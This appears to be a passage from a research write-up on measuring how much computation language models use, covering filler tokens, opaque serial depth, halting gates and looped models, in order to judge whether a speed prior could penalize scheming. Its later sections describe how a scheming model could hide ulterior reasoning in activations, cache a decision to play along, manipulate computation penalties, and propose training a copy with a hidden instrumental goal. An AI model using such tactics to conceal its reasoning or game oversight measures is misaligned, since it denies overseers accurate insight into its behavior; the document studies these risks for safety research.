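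Language models seem to use a mixture of the two methods. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features work out the last digit, 5, while others estimate the sum at around 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. They note that their results agree with an earlier study of neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, which described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", with many heuristics working at the same time and each narrowing down the answer a little.

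This method uses few steps but a lot of width. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition, whereas the column method would need 300 neurons. The dictionary may have inflated the feature count, but Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in the neurons too, so the dictionary is probably not the only reason the count is high.

A schemer's decision to behave well in training could add depth or width to the computation. If the network has stored many situations in which to behave well, the decision could use many neurons without adding any serial steps. Measuring only depth would then show no extra computation, and counting active features on a single prompt might show almost none.

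### Comparing two behaviors in one model

Many of these problems matter less when researchers compare two behaviors in the same model with the same procedure. If a dictionary splits every feature in two, both counts double and their ratio stays the same. The comparison can still fail when the procedure affects the two counts differently.

Comparing the circuit sizes of two behaviors requires a dictionary that reconstructs the network equally well on both sets of prompts. Otherwise, a rare behavior can look small because error nodes may contain more of the computation on unusual prompts. The prompts should also have the same length, because an attribution graph counts a feature once for every position at which it is active. The circuits also need to reach the same faithfulness, which is harder if the model performs one of the behaviors less reliably.

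The same behavior should also have the larger circuit over a range of thresholds, just as the order of sparse and ordinary models held when Gao and colleagues compared them at many target losses. Repeating the search shows how much of a difference in size comes from the search itself. If five searches from different starting points give 190 to 215 components for one behavior and 245 to 270 for the other, the second circuit is probably larger. If the ranges are 190 to 260 and 200 to 270, they overlap too much to show which circuit is larger.

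Speed-prior arguments depend on how many components a behavior adds to those the network already uses. If two circuits have 100 components each and share 60, they occupy 140 together, so the second behavior adds only 40. If a schemer uses the same components to understand the prompt and to check for a chance to escape, the check may have a large circuit and still add very little width.

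## Computation spread over several token positions

The computation behind a behavior can be spread across token positions as well as components. At every position, each attention head computes a key, which determines how much later positions attend to that position, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The network stores both in a cache, so later positions can use the results of earlier computation without repeating it.

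Suppose the network, given the Dallas prompt, uses 20 layers at the position of "Dallas" to find "Texas", then only 5 layers at the last position to retrieve the state and turn it into "Austin". A researcher who measured only the last position would count 5 layers, though the answer depends on 25. If the next sentence is a question about the governor of the same state, the network can reuse the cached "Texas", and it is unclear which answer the 20 layers should count toward.

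### Longer prompts add width, written tokens add depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the number of layers limits the longest chain of dependent steps in one forward pass, because attention uses up a layer each time it moves information to a later position. In a 64-layer network, such a chain passes through at most 64 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

A longer prompt adds a little serial depth because attention has to sum over more positions. For Gemma 3 1B, the upper bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps for T tokens. Going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 raises the bound from 4,450 to 4,490, an increase of less than 1 percent. By contrast, a recurrent network passes a running state from each token to the next without using up layers, so the longest chain of serial steps grows with the length of the text.

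Each token that the model writes and reads back in can increase serial depth by as much as one full pass. Ten written tokens allow a chain of up to 640 layers in the 64-layer network, if each pass depends on the token before it. But a choice among 129,000 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. The cache holds much more than a token does, but later positions can use layer 40's cached results only in layer 41 and above.

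A written token adds depth only if it carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. A row of dots that is the same for every question carries no result, so it gives the model more width but almost no extra depth, even if the model generates the dots itself.

### Whether models prepare for later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two reasons why computation at one position might help at a later one. With **pre-caching**, the model computes something for later use that doesn't help predict the next token. With **breadcrumbs**, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help later. Only pre-caching takes capacity away from the current prediction.

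One test for pre-caching, which is computation done at one token position for use at later ones, is "myopic" training. This stops errors at later tokens from adjusting the computation at earlier ones. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but it isn't trained to prepare information there for later use. The amount by which an ordinary model outperforms a myopic one is a measure of pre-caching.

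In one artificial task, the network received random numbers x and sometimes had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this by computing each sine when its number arrives and adding them up later. When the sum was needed 30 percent of the time, the normalized error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

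Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. GPT-2 small reached a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version without access to earlier tokens. Most of the benefit of earlier positions therefore came without computation done specifically for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that used the ordinary GPT-2's computation at earlier positions and had to predict only the next token. This model didn't have to prepare for later tokens and reached 3.26, so that preparation seems to have raised GPT-2's error by only about 0.02. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size, up to the largest model tested, at 2.8 billion parameters.

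*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a wider gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with an error of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and texts, and because Rofin and colleagues also prevented later tokens from training the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values. Wu and colleagues allowed this.

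Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature needed at one position may also appear at others where no prediction uses it. Counting active features at every position would include these unused features.

They also warn against treating a readable future token as evidence of planning. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed features one at a time and compared each removal's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. The features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than others to a linear readout of upcoming tokens, as one would expect from breadcrumbs. How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a short horizon for text from an artificial grammar and a longer one for finding paths.

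### Filler tokens and repeated problems

If extra positions provide useful width, a model should answer better when meaningless filler tokens separate the question from the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that, after suitable training, a model can do as well with filler tokens as with written reasoning on certain tasks. However, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens.

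Later models do benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer math problems immediately, with no written reasoning. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right without filler and 51 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before the answer. Placeholder Latin text worked as well as the numbers, and so did stating the problem five times.

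Early words in a problem can't attend to later ones, so repeating the problem may also help by letting every word of the second copy attend to the whole first copy. Ten copies raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems from 53 to 68 percent, while counting to 100 lowered it from 53 to 32 percent.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are the accuracies, in percent, for five of them:

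| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7 to 91.7 percent on arithmetic. But its interface, like GPT-5.5's, didn't let the researchers write the start of the response, so selection effects may have influenced the result.

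A gain from filler tokens doesn't prove that the model worked on the question at those positions, because extra tokens also shift the positions of other tokens and redistribute attention. Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, so the filler positions had no access to the numbers in the problem. Qwen3-235B still did better with filler on multiplication problems given without examples.

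The best evidence that models sometimes compute at filler positions comes from *Reading Between the Dots* by Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026). They asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. With ten dots in DeepSeek V3, the first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing.

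Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used these values by copying the cached keys and values at the filler positions from one prompt to another that differed in one fact. When the question had one fact to look up and 100 dots followed it, the answer to the first prompt rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second prompt's possible next tokens, and became the model's answer in 13 percent of cases. For sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93 percent of the effect of copying all the filler positions, and the other 41 had little effect.

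Filler helped most on short systems of equations with random numbers, where DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without it, but spread out over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is consistent with filler adding width and written steps adding depth, but Brauer and colleagues compared the patterns only by eye, on a single task.

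Models can generate the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5 did so in 71 percent of attempts when told not to reason in words. On those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 39 percent.

### How far models get without writing

Filler provides only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 91 percent when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, 45 points higher than when it answered immediately. Filler or repetition recovered about 6 of those points. With five copies of the problem, the model solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high school student three to four minutes.

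Questions that require chaining facts together are also hard. Brauer and colleagues cite an earlier result from Greenblatt: Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18 percent of three-hop questions without writing anything first, and 34 percent after 300 counting tokens. Filler can help even though it adds almost no depth, because the model may have had enough layers to follow the chain but too few token positions to look up several candidates at once.

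These limits change quickly between models. GPT-5.5 was almost perfect on arithmetic with five to seven operations, while Opus 4.5 got less than half of these problems right. So even if an earlier model needed written steps for a behavior, a researcher can't assume that a newer model does.

### Opaque serial depth

The depth bounds in the first section come from work on how much a model can compute without producing readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define **opaque serial depth** as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable intermediate result. If written tokens count as interpretable, a new chain starts at each one.

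In the 64-layer example model, one pass over a ten-token prompt takes about 4,400 serial steps. If the model then writes 100 tokens of reasoning, the full chain can be about 450,000 steps long, but the longer text raises the opaque serial depth only to about 4,600. Some experimental designs instead feed the model's final vector back into the first layer. If the model does this 100 times, nearly the whole chain is opaque.

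A text diffusion model revises a whole block of tokens over several rounds, so its opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether the tokens between rounds count as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if those tokens are interpretable. If they aren't, the depth is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, which can be as high as 48.

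Sheffield and colleagues decide whether a token counts as readable by how developers trained the model. The model must have first learned the token by imitating material that people can understand, and its developers must not have added new outputs that lack a meaning people can understand or modified the model to treat tokens as another kind of data. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a model that reasons in a special vocabulary instead of words, and those tokens don't count as readable. Ordinary reasoning text does, even if later training makes it garbled. By this standard, no open model that reasons in text has an opaque serial depth above 17,000.

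Developers can also train a model to do several steps in one forward pass that it used to write out. The model's opaque serial depth stays the same because the architecture hasn't changed, but the behavior now uses more of that depth.

### Three ways to count

Measuring a behavior's total computation requires specifying which tokens to include. Suppose a 64-layer model answers the tungsten question, 74 + 6 = 80, in two ways. In the silent version, the prompt ends with ten dots and the model writes only "80". In the written version, the prompt has no dots and the model writes "74", "+", "6", "=" and "80". The unit of computation is one layer's work at one position. Reading the question takes the same work in both versions, so it can be left out.

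In the silent version, 30 layers matter at each dot and 8 at the answer. In the written version, 30 layers matter for each of the two facts, 2 for each symbol and 12 for the sum. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice of rule affects the comparison:

| What is counted | Silent | Written | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that matter for the answer token only | 8 | 12 | Silent |
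| Layers that matter at all positions | 308 | 76 | Written |
| All layers for all generated tokens | 64 | 320 | Silent |

Counting only the computation at the answer token underestimates how much the silent version uses, because it leaves out the computation at the dots. This count is suitable for studying the last step, but not for measuring how much computation the whole behavior uses.

Counting **all positions that matter** comes closest to what speed-prior arguments need. It is also the hardest rule to apply, because researchers have to intervene at many layers and positions. Csordás and colleagues did this partially by skipping layers only at earlier tokens, as did Curth and colleagues in their patching experiments on family stories. Researchers also have to decide how to count shared work. If a later question reuses the value 74, the 30 layers used to compute that value could count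 only toward the first answer, fully toward both answers, or half toward each.

Counting **all generated tokens** is easy and reflects what developers pay for when a model writes more, but it ignores work done on the prompt. If the model wrote the ten dots itself instead of reading them in the prompt, the silent version's count would rise from 64 to 704, even though the computation behind the answer would be almost the same.

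None of the three rules gives the serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. In the silent version this chain is 38 layers, 30 to find a number and 8 to finish the sum. In the written version it is 42 layers, because the two lookups don't depend on each other and the chain includes only one of them, followed by 12 layers of addition. Although its chain is slightly longer, the written version does much less total work.

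### What this means for a scheming reasoning model

A reasoning model could do its ulterior reasoning in written tokens. If a task takes 2,000 tokens and a scheming model writes 20 more about its real goal, it runs 1 percent more forward passes. If training penalizes length, these extra tokens can directly lower the reward, unlike extra computation in otherwise unused layers within a pass. Developers might also notice the tokens.

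A penalty on length could remove the extra reasoning or move it somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. Baherwani and colleagues tested for the second effect in Qwen3-235B. They gave the model two questions and lowered its reward as reasoning about the second question made up a larger share of the total. The model could have moved some of that reasoning into its text about the first question. It did make the first text longer, but deleting that text didn't reduce its accuracy on the second question. This is only weak evidence that penalties don't move reasoning elsewhere, because padding the first text was such an easy way to get the reward.

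The ulterior reasoning could also happen in hidden activations while the model writes about its task. It would then add no tokens and would lower performance only if it took up capacity that the task needed. Baherwani and colleagues tested a simple form of this by telling Opus 4.5 to multiply two four-digit numbers but answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5 to 44.5 percent without reducing its accuracy on the others. The extra task was very easy, since a product is odd exactly when both numbers are, and filler gave no significant gain on two harder conditions. Deciding whether there is a real chance to escape would probably take much more computation.

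Finally, the model could reach its conclusion once and reuse it. Suppose the decision to play along takes 10 layers, and the model then writes 2,000 tokens with 64 layers each, or 128,000 units of work. Repeating the decision at every token would take 20,000 units, or about 16 percent of the total. Making it once and reading the cached result in one layer at every token would take 2,010 units, or 1.6 percent. If the ulterior goal could affect only five of the tokens, and the model read the result only at those, the decision would take 15 units, or about 0.01 percent. A researcher who measured one of those five tokens would find a single extra layer in the second and third cases. A researcher who counted written tokens would find no difference in any of the three.

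## Networks that decide how long to compute

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, so researchers must intervene on the network to find out how much of that computation a behavior needs. Some networks can stop early or repeat layers, and researchers can count the steps these networks take. But the count depends on how developers trained the network to stop.

### Halting probabilities

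*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes an early method, which adds a halting unit to a recurrent network. The network applies the same weights repeatedly, and after each step the halting unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The network stops once the sum of these values reaches 0.99. Its answer is an average of the outputs from all the steps, weighted by their halting values, except that the last output gets whatever weight is needed to bring the total to 1.

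With no limit, such a network tends to compute for as long as it can, so Graves added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + τ × (number of steps + leftover weight)

Here τ is the penalty for each step. The number of steps changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training, which in practice reduces the leftover weight instead.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, gave the halting values a different meaning. In their design, λ(n) is the probability that the network stops at step n if it has not stopped earlier. The probability that it stops at exactly step n is then

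p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n−1))

and the expected number of steps is the sum of n × p(n). Suppose the halting probabilities at three steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The network stops at step 1 with probability 0.5, at step 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and at step 3 with the remaining 0.25. The expected number of steps is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75.

With the same three values, adaptive computation time would take exactly two steps, because 0.5 + 0.5 exceeds 0.99. Some newer models stop when the cumulative probability, here 0.5, 0.75 and 1, reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives one step, 0.7 gives two and 0.9 gives three, so a step count is hard to interpret without the stopping rule.

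PonderNet's training loss is the average of the prediction errors at each step, weighted by p(n), plus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between p(n) and a geometric distribution that the developers choose. If that distribution has a halting probability of 0.1 at every step, its average is about ten steps. The penalty pulls the network toward this chosen length rather than simply increasing with each step.

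### How the price of a step changes the count

Suppose a network's prediction error on a task is 0.50 after one step, 0.20 after two and 0.15 after three. With a fixed price per step, the total loss is:

| Price per step | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Three steps |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Two steps |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.35 | One step |

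Graves trained networks to apply up to ten logic operations in a row, varying the penalty on computation while keeping the task the same. With the lowest penalties, the networks clustered around five or six steps, about the average number of operations. With high penalties, they took a single step and did no better than networks without a halting unit.

On the parity task, which is to decide whether a list contains an odd number of ones, the successful networks took more steps for longer lists. The number of steps generally grew faster with list length when the penalty per step was smaller. Graves suspects that a larger penalty makes a network process larger chunks of the list at each step. If so, the penalty reduces the number of serial steps partly by increasing how much the network computes in parallel within each step.

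PonderNet was less sensitive to this choice. On parity, networks trained with a prior that averaged ten steps used about three. Training failed only with a prior that averaged roughly one step.

### Early exit and mixture-of-depths

An early-exit transformer has output heads at intermediate layers and stops when one gives a confident enough prediction. A token that exits at layer 20 of 64 skips the remaining 44 layers.

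Mixture-of-depths lets a token skip some layers and use later ones. At certain layers, a small router gives each token a score, and the layer processes only the tokens with the highest scores. The network multiplies the layer's output by the score, so training adjusts the router along with the other weights. In the best design Raposo and colleagues found, every other layer processes only 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5 percent.

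In a 64-layer network of this kind, 32 layers process every token and 32 process one token in eight, so the average is 36 layers per token, whatever the text. A single token can receive anywhere from 32 to 64 layers, but only at the expense of other tokens in the same text. The router's choices therefore show relative allocation within a text and can't show that one text needs more computation than another. (When the model generates text, it can't compare a token with later ones, so it has to predict which tokens would have scored highest, and the total is fixed only approximately.)

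In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues found that the model's predictions tended to be less certain at tokens processed by more layers. But when a token skips a layer, later tokens can't attend to it there. The router may therefore send a token through a layer because a later prediction depends on it, even if the current prediction is easy.

According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), LongCat-Flash assigns each token a fixed number of experts, but some experts perform no computation, so the total computation varies from token to token.

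### Looped language models

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two opening layers, a repeatable block of four layers, and two closing layers. Repeating the block 32 times gives 132 layers of computation. The number of repeats was random during training, averaging about 32, so the model never learned a rule for stopping. They added one afterward, which stops the model when two successive repeats give almost the same prediction, with a KL divergence below 0.0005. Using this rule changed the model's score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56.

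Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two Ouro models that learn when to stop, one with 24 layers and one with 48. Each can run its whole stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, a gate outputs a halting probability, which works as in PonderNet. Without a correction, the gate would learn to always use the last loop. Later loops predict better at first, so the gate shifts probability to them. They then receive more of the training and improve further, so the gate shifts still more probability to them. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues reward spreading the probability over all four loops during training. *CHASE* (2026) does the same in a looped version of Mamba, a different kind of language model.

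Zhu and colleagues then froze the model and trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when another loop would lower the prediction error by more than about 0.005. On MMLU, the model reached about 66 percent accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67 percent when it always ran four. Lowering the 0.005 threshold would raise the average number of loops, even if the questions and the rest of the model stayed the same.

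The gate can also change the computation it measures. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped networks on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some networks learned a gate together with the task. Others learned only the task, with fixed weights on the error at each loop, and stopped when their top answer had a large enough lead over the second. These are the average numbers of loops that each kind needed for 95 percent accuracy:

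| Stopping rule | Equal weight on all loops | More weight on early loops |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top answer | 2.19 | 1.38 |
| Simple learned gate | 4.49 | 2.80 |
| Larger learned gate | 4.30 | 3.58 |

The task and the basic network are the same, yet the count varies more than threefold. To find out why, Popescu and colleagues froze some of the networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on networks trained without a gate, but did no better than the original gate on networks trained with one. Training with the gate had evidently changed how early the network reached good answers, so replacing the gate afterward couldn't recover the lower count.

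Learned gates can also vary between training runs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that PonderNet-style halting was less accurate and less consistent than a reinforcement learning method on binary addition problems unlike those in training.

### Whether the count rises with difficulty

The clearest increases in computation come from artificial tasks. Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on parity with up to 48 bits. When they tested it on 49 to 96 bits, it went from about three steps to five and stayed almost perfectly accurate. Graves found that the most efficient networks took about one more step for each additional digit in an addition problem. Popescu and colleagues found that learned gates gave expressions with more operations a higher probability of stopping late. But some of Graves's networks took more than ten steps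 even for a single logic operation.

The results for language models are mixed. In *AdaPonderLM* (2026), easier tokens exited earlier, but the models averaged 3.7 to 3.8 of a possible four steps, which leaves little room for differences between tokens. Geiping and colleagues' model stopped earlier on high school mathematics than on most other subjects and took an average of 3.5 more steps on questions about moral scenarios. This doesn't match a simple ranking by difficulty, though mathematical text may be easy to predict token by token even when the problem is hard.

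Popescu and colleagues also tested the released Ouro models. ARC-Challenge contains harder science questions than ARC-Easy, but the gates used slightly fewer loops on it:

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B, average loops | Ouro 2.6B, average loops |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2.72 | 3.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.65 | 3.38 |
| MMLU | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| HellaSwag | 3.94 | 2.93 |

HellaSwag has the highest count in one model and the lowest in the other. These counts aren't evidence against an effect of difficulty, because Popescu and colleagues chose a separate stopping threshold for each model and benchmark. To compare difficulty, researchers should use one threshold for all the questions.

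Researchers can also avoid the gate by fixing the number of loops and measuring accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' results, going from two loops to four raised the smaller Ouro model's accuracy from 80.3 to 84.0 percent on ARC-Easy and from 54.9 to 60.9 percent on the harder ARC-Challenge. Which set benefited more depends on how the gain is measured. ARC-Challenge gained more percentage points, but the extra loops removed 19 percent of the remaining errors on ARC-Easy and 13 percent on ARC-Challenge.

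The contrast is larger for mathematics and science olympiad problems. A version of the smaller model trained to reason in writing solved 2 percent of them with one loop per token, 60 percent with two and 72 percent with four. One loop isn't enough for these problems, but part of the contrast comes from errors that accumulate over long solutions.

It may be better to compare the step count with how much extra computation would help than with difficulty. Graves's network for predicting Wikipedia text took extra steps at the ends of words and sentences, but not within random identification numbers. The digits were hard to predict, but more computation would not have helped.

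### One count for everything the token needs

Like inneratom-ai's neuron counts, a halting gate's count covers everything that goes into predicting a token. If an Ouro model runs three loops before answering "Austin", nobody can tell from the count how many of those loops it needed to look up Texas. A control question can help, as it does with layer removal, but the count is coarse because one loop is 24 layers in the smaller Ouro model and 48 in the larger. A schemer that needs one extra layer will usually finish within the same loop.

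The stopping rules also depend only on the prediction. A scheming model's check for a chance to escape usually leaves the next token unchanged, so a rule that stops once the prediction settles won't add loops for the check. The check could run alongside the task for three loops without increasing the loop count.

Results from looped models may not apply to ordinary transformers, because looping changes what a network learns easily. Zhu and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations. A network with 12 separate layers got 35 percent of the longest expressions right. A network that ran three layers four times, using the same amount of computation, got 92 percent. A looped network can reuse one learned step, so it might need fewer additional parameters than an ordinary transformer to do ten steps of ulterior reasoning.

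A small experiment by Csordás and colleagues suggests the same. They compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts model that shares weights across layers, at 244 million parameters each. MoEUT does not choose when to stop, so they measured its use of depth with residual erasure. MoEUT used more depth than the standard transformer, and its use of depth seemed to vary more with the input, but they judged this from four math problems. Using more depth also did not always improve results. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 36 percent and the standard transformer 41 percent. When neither model was trained to predict the questions, MoEUT scored 63 percent and the standard transformer 48 percent.

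### Proposals for a speed prior

Alignment researchers have proposed using pondering and early exit to favor models that compute less. In one proposal, the network can feed its output back in as input and run again. Developers begin training with a few runs per task and slowly add more until performance is good enough, which limits the maximum computation. To limit the average instead, they could penalize each run or train a second model to predict the fewest runs a task needs. With early exit, they would penalize answers from later layers more heavily.

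A penalty on the number of runs can detect smaller differences in computation when each run has fewer layers. Suppose a sincere program needs 50 layers and a scheming one needs 60. If each run has 48 layers, both programs need two runs and receive the same penalty. If each run has four layers, they need 13 and 15 runs, so the scheming program receives a larger penalty. But a very small network may be unable to learn some tasks however often it runs. Early exit avoids this trade-off because the penalty can count individual layers.

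The penalty on computation is also hard to set. If it is too low, it has little effect, and if it is too high, the model may skip computation the task requires. Developers could start with a high penalty and lower it until performance is acceptable, but they would have to choose how fast to lower it. A high penalty could also favor something like a lookup table, which answers the training tasks quickly but fails on new ones.

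A model that already schemes might manipulate the process. It could withhold a key detail until the last layers, so that early answers are poor and training allows it more time. It could also make tasks look harder to the second model, which is why the proposal suggests training that model separately. A schemer with memory could store its conclusions and avoid most of the penalty on computation. And if its reasoning fits into the lower layers, early exit won't remove it.

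These proposals also have the problem Hubinger raises, because penalizing the whole network's computation doesn't guarantee that a search inside the network will select a fast or sincere policy.

### When training exploits the measure

Training that penalizes a measure of computation favors any change that lowers the measure, including changes that don't reduce the computation itself. Graves reports that networks learned to lower the penalty without computing less when they were penalized for their expected number of steps, calculated as in PonderNet, but still averaged their outputs over all the steps.

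Suppose the network sets its first halting value to 0.98, just below the threshold of 0.99, and the next eight to zero. At step 10 it sets the halting value to 1 and stops. The expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network ran ten. The output from step 10 has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the network can make that output a thousand times larger than the first, so it still determines the answer.

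PonderNet closes this loophole because it averages the errors at each step rather than the outputs. A network that puts 98 percent of its probability on the first step has to give a good answer at that step. But a correct step count can still miss computation that has moved elsewhere. If training penalizes loops, a network could do more work in parallel within each loop or reuse results from earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues found that starting each token from the final state of the previous one saved one to two loops. The count at a token then leaves out earlier work that the token relies on.

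Developers who penalize loops could check whether the network has exchanged serial steps for width. If the average falls from four loops to three, they could compare how many neurons the behavior needs before and after. A large increase would suggest that it has. This check works only while the neuron count plays no part in training, since the network could otherwise learn to exploit that measure too.

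## Testing whether a hidden or instrumental goal takes more computation

A penalty on computation can discourage scheming only if a schemer uses more computation than a sincere model. No published study seems to have tested this directly by training two models to behave alike for different reasons and measuring how much computation each uses. Existing methods are good enough for such a test, though the difference may be very small.

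### Two copies with the same answers

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Each answer then takes one forward pass, and two accurate models produce the same text. Researchers make two copies of one network and train each on invented documents that give it a reason to answer correctly. The documents for the sincere copy describe a model that values correct answers for their own sake. The documents for the ulterior copy describe a model that wants to be chosen by Norwell, a fictional company that chooses models that answer correctly. The researchers then train both copies on the same questions and answers.

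To test whether each copy learned its goal, researchers need prompts for which the two goals lead to different answers, which ordinary questions don't provide. One example is a notice that Norwell now chooses models that always answer "C". Only the ulterior copy, not the sincere one, should switch to "C". Researchers have to keep these prompts out of training, or the copies could memorize the right reaction.

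The two goals should also be equally new to the network. An ordinary chat model has already been trained to answer correctly, so the sincere copy would have little to learn, and anything training added to the ulterior copy would be mistaken for extra computation used for scheming. Starting from a network trained only to predict text reduces this problem. Researchers could also train a third copy on the same facts about Norwell, but with correct answers as an end in itself. Comparing it with the ulterior copy would separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the facts about Norwell.

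All copies need the same number of training tokens, the same training settings, and documents of similar length and style. They should also end up equally accurate and confident. If the measure uses features, one dictionary should cover all the copies and reconstruct each copy's activations equally well.

A fourth copy can show whether the measures are able to detect a difference in computation. Every prompt names a city, which the other copies can ignore. This copy has to look up the city's state, check whether the state is on a memorized list, and answer only if it is. Some training prompts name cities that fail the check, so skipping it would produce errors, but the researchers measure only prompts that pass. On those prompts, the copy gives the same answers as the others but does two more lookups. If the measures don't detect these lookups, finding no difference for the ulterior copy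 is only weak evidence that it does no extra computation.

Researchers should fix their thresholds, prompts and predictions before comparing the copies. The predictions depend on how the ulterior copy uses its goal:

| The ulterior copy | Layer at which the answer is readable | Components in use | Effect of editing its belief about Norwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about Norwell, then starts on the question | Later | More | Answer changes |
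| Reasons about Norwell while working on the question | Same | More | Answer changes |
| Has stored the conclusion "answer correctly" | Same | About the same | Answer stays the same |

The edit in the last column works like replacing "Texas" with "California" on the Dallas prompt. On an ordinary question, researchers replace the features for "Norwell chooses correct answers" with those for "Norwell chooses C".

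### Looking for a difference of one layer

If each layer performs ten steps, Carlsmith's ten steps of ulterior reasoning take one layer. That is 0.1 percent of a 1,000-layer network, 1.25 percent of an 80-layer one and about 8 percent of a 12-layer one. The difference is therefore relatively larger in a shallow network, if the network can learn the ulterior goal at all.

Measured depths vary by more than one layer for many other reasons. In one 48-layer model, Hu and colleagues' metrics gave depths that differed by 15 to 18 layers on the same task. Fine-tuning can also change the measured depth when no hidden goal is involved. After a 7-billion-parameter math model was trained to reason at length, its effective depth by cosine similarity rose from 11 to 16 layers on GSM8K but stayed at 16 on the other two tasks. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training changed each value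 by at most one layer, but one layer is as much as Carlsmith's ten steps would take.

The wording of a prompt has a similar effect. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) pressured a 32-layer model to change its answers by telling it what a group of others had answered. Across five versions of this pressure, the layer at which the logit lens first showed a lasting effect ranged from 14 to 17.

Comparing the two copies on the same questions removes much of this variation. If the measured depth has a standard deviation of σ across questions, and the copies' values have a correlation of ρ, then

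variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With σ = 3 and unrelated questions (ρ = 0), the variance is 18, which gives the earlier figure of 72 questions per copy for a one-layer difference. If both copies get the same questions and ρ is 0.9, the variance falls to 1.8 and 8 questions are enough.

Asking more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the true difference is one layer and the measured difference varies across pairs of copies with a standard deviation of one layer, researchers need about 10 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the true difference. If the standard deviation is three layers, they need more than 70 pairs.

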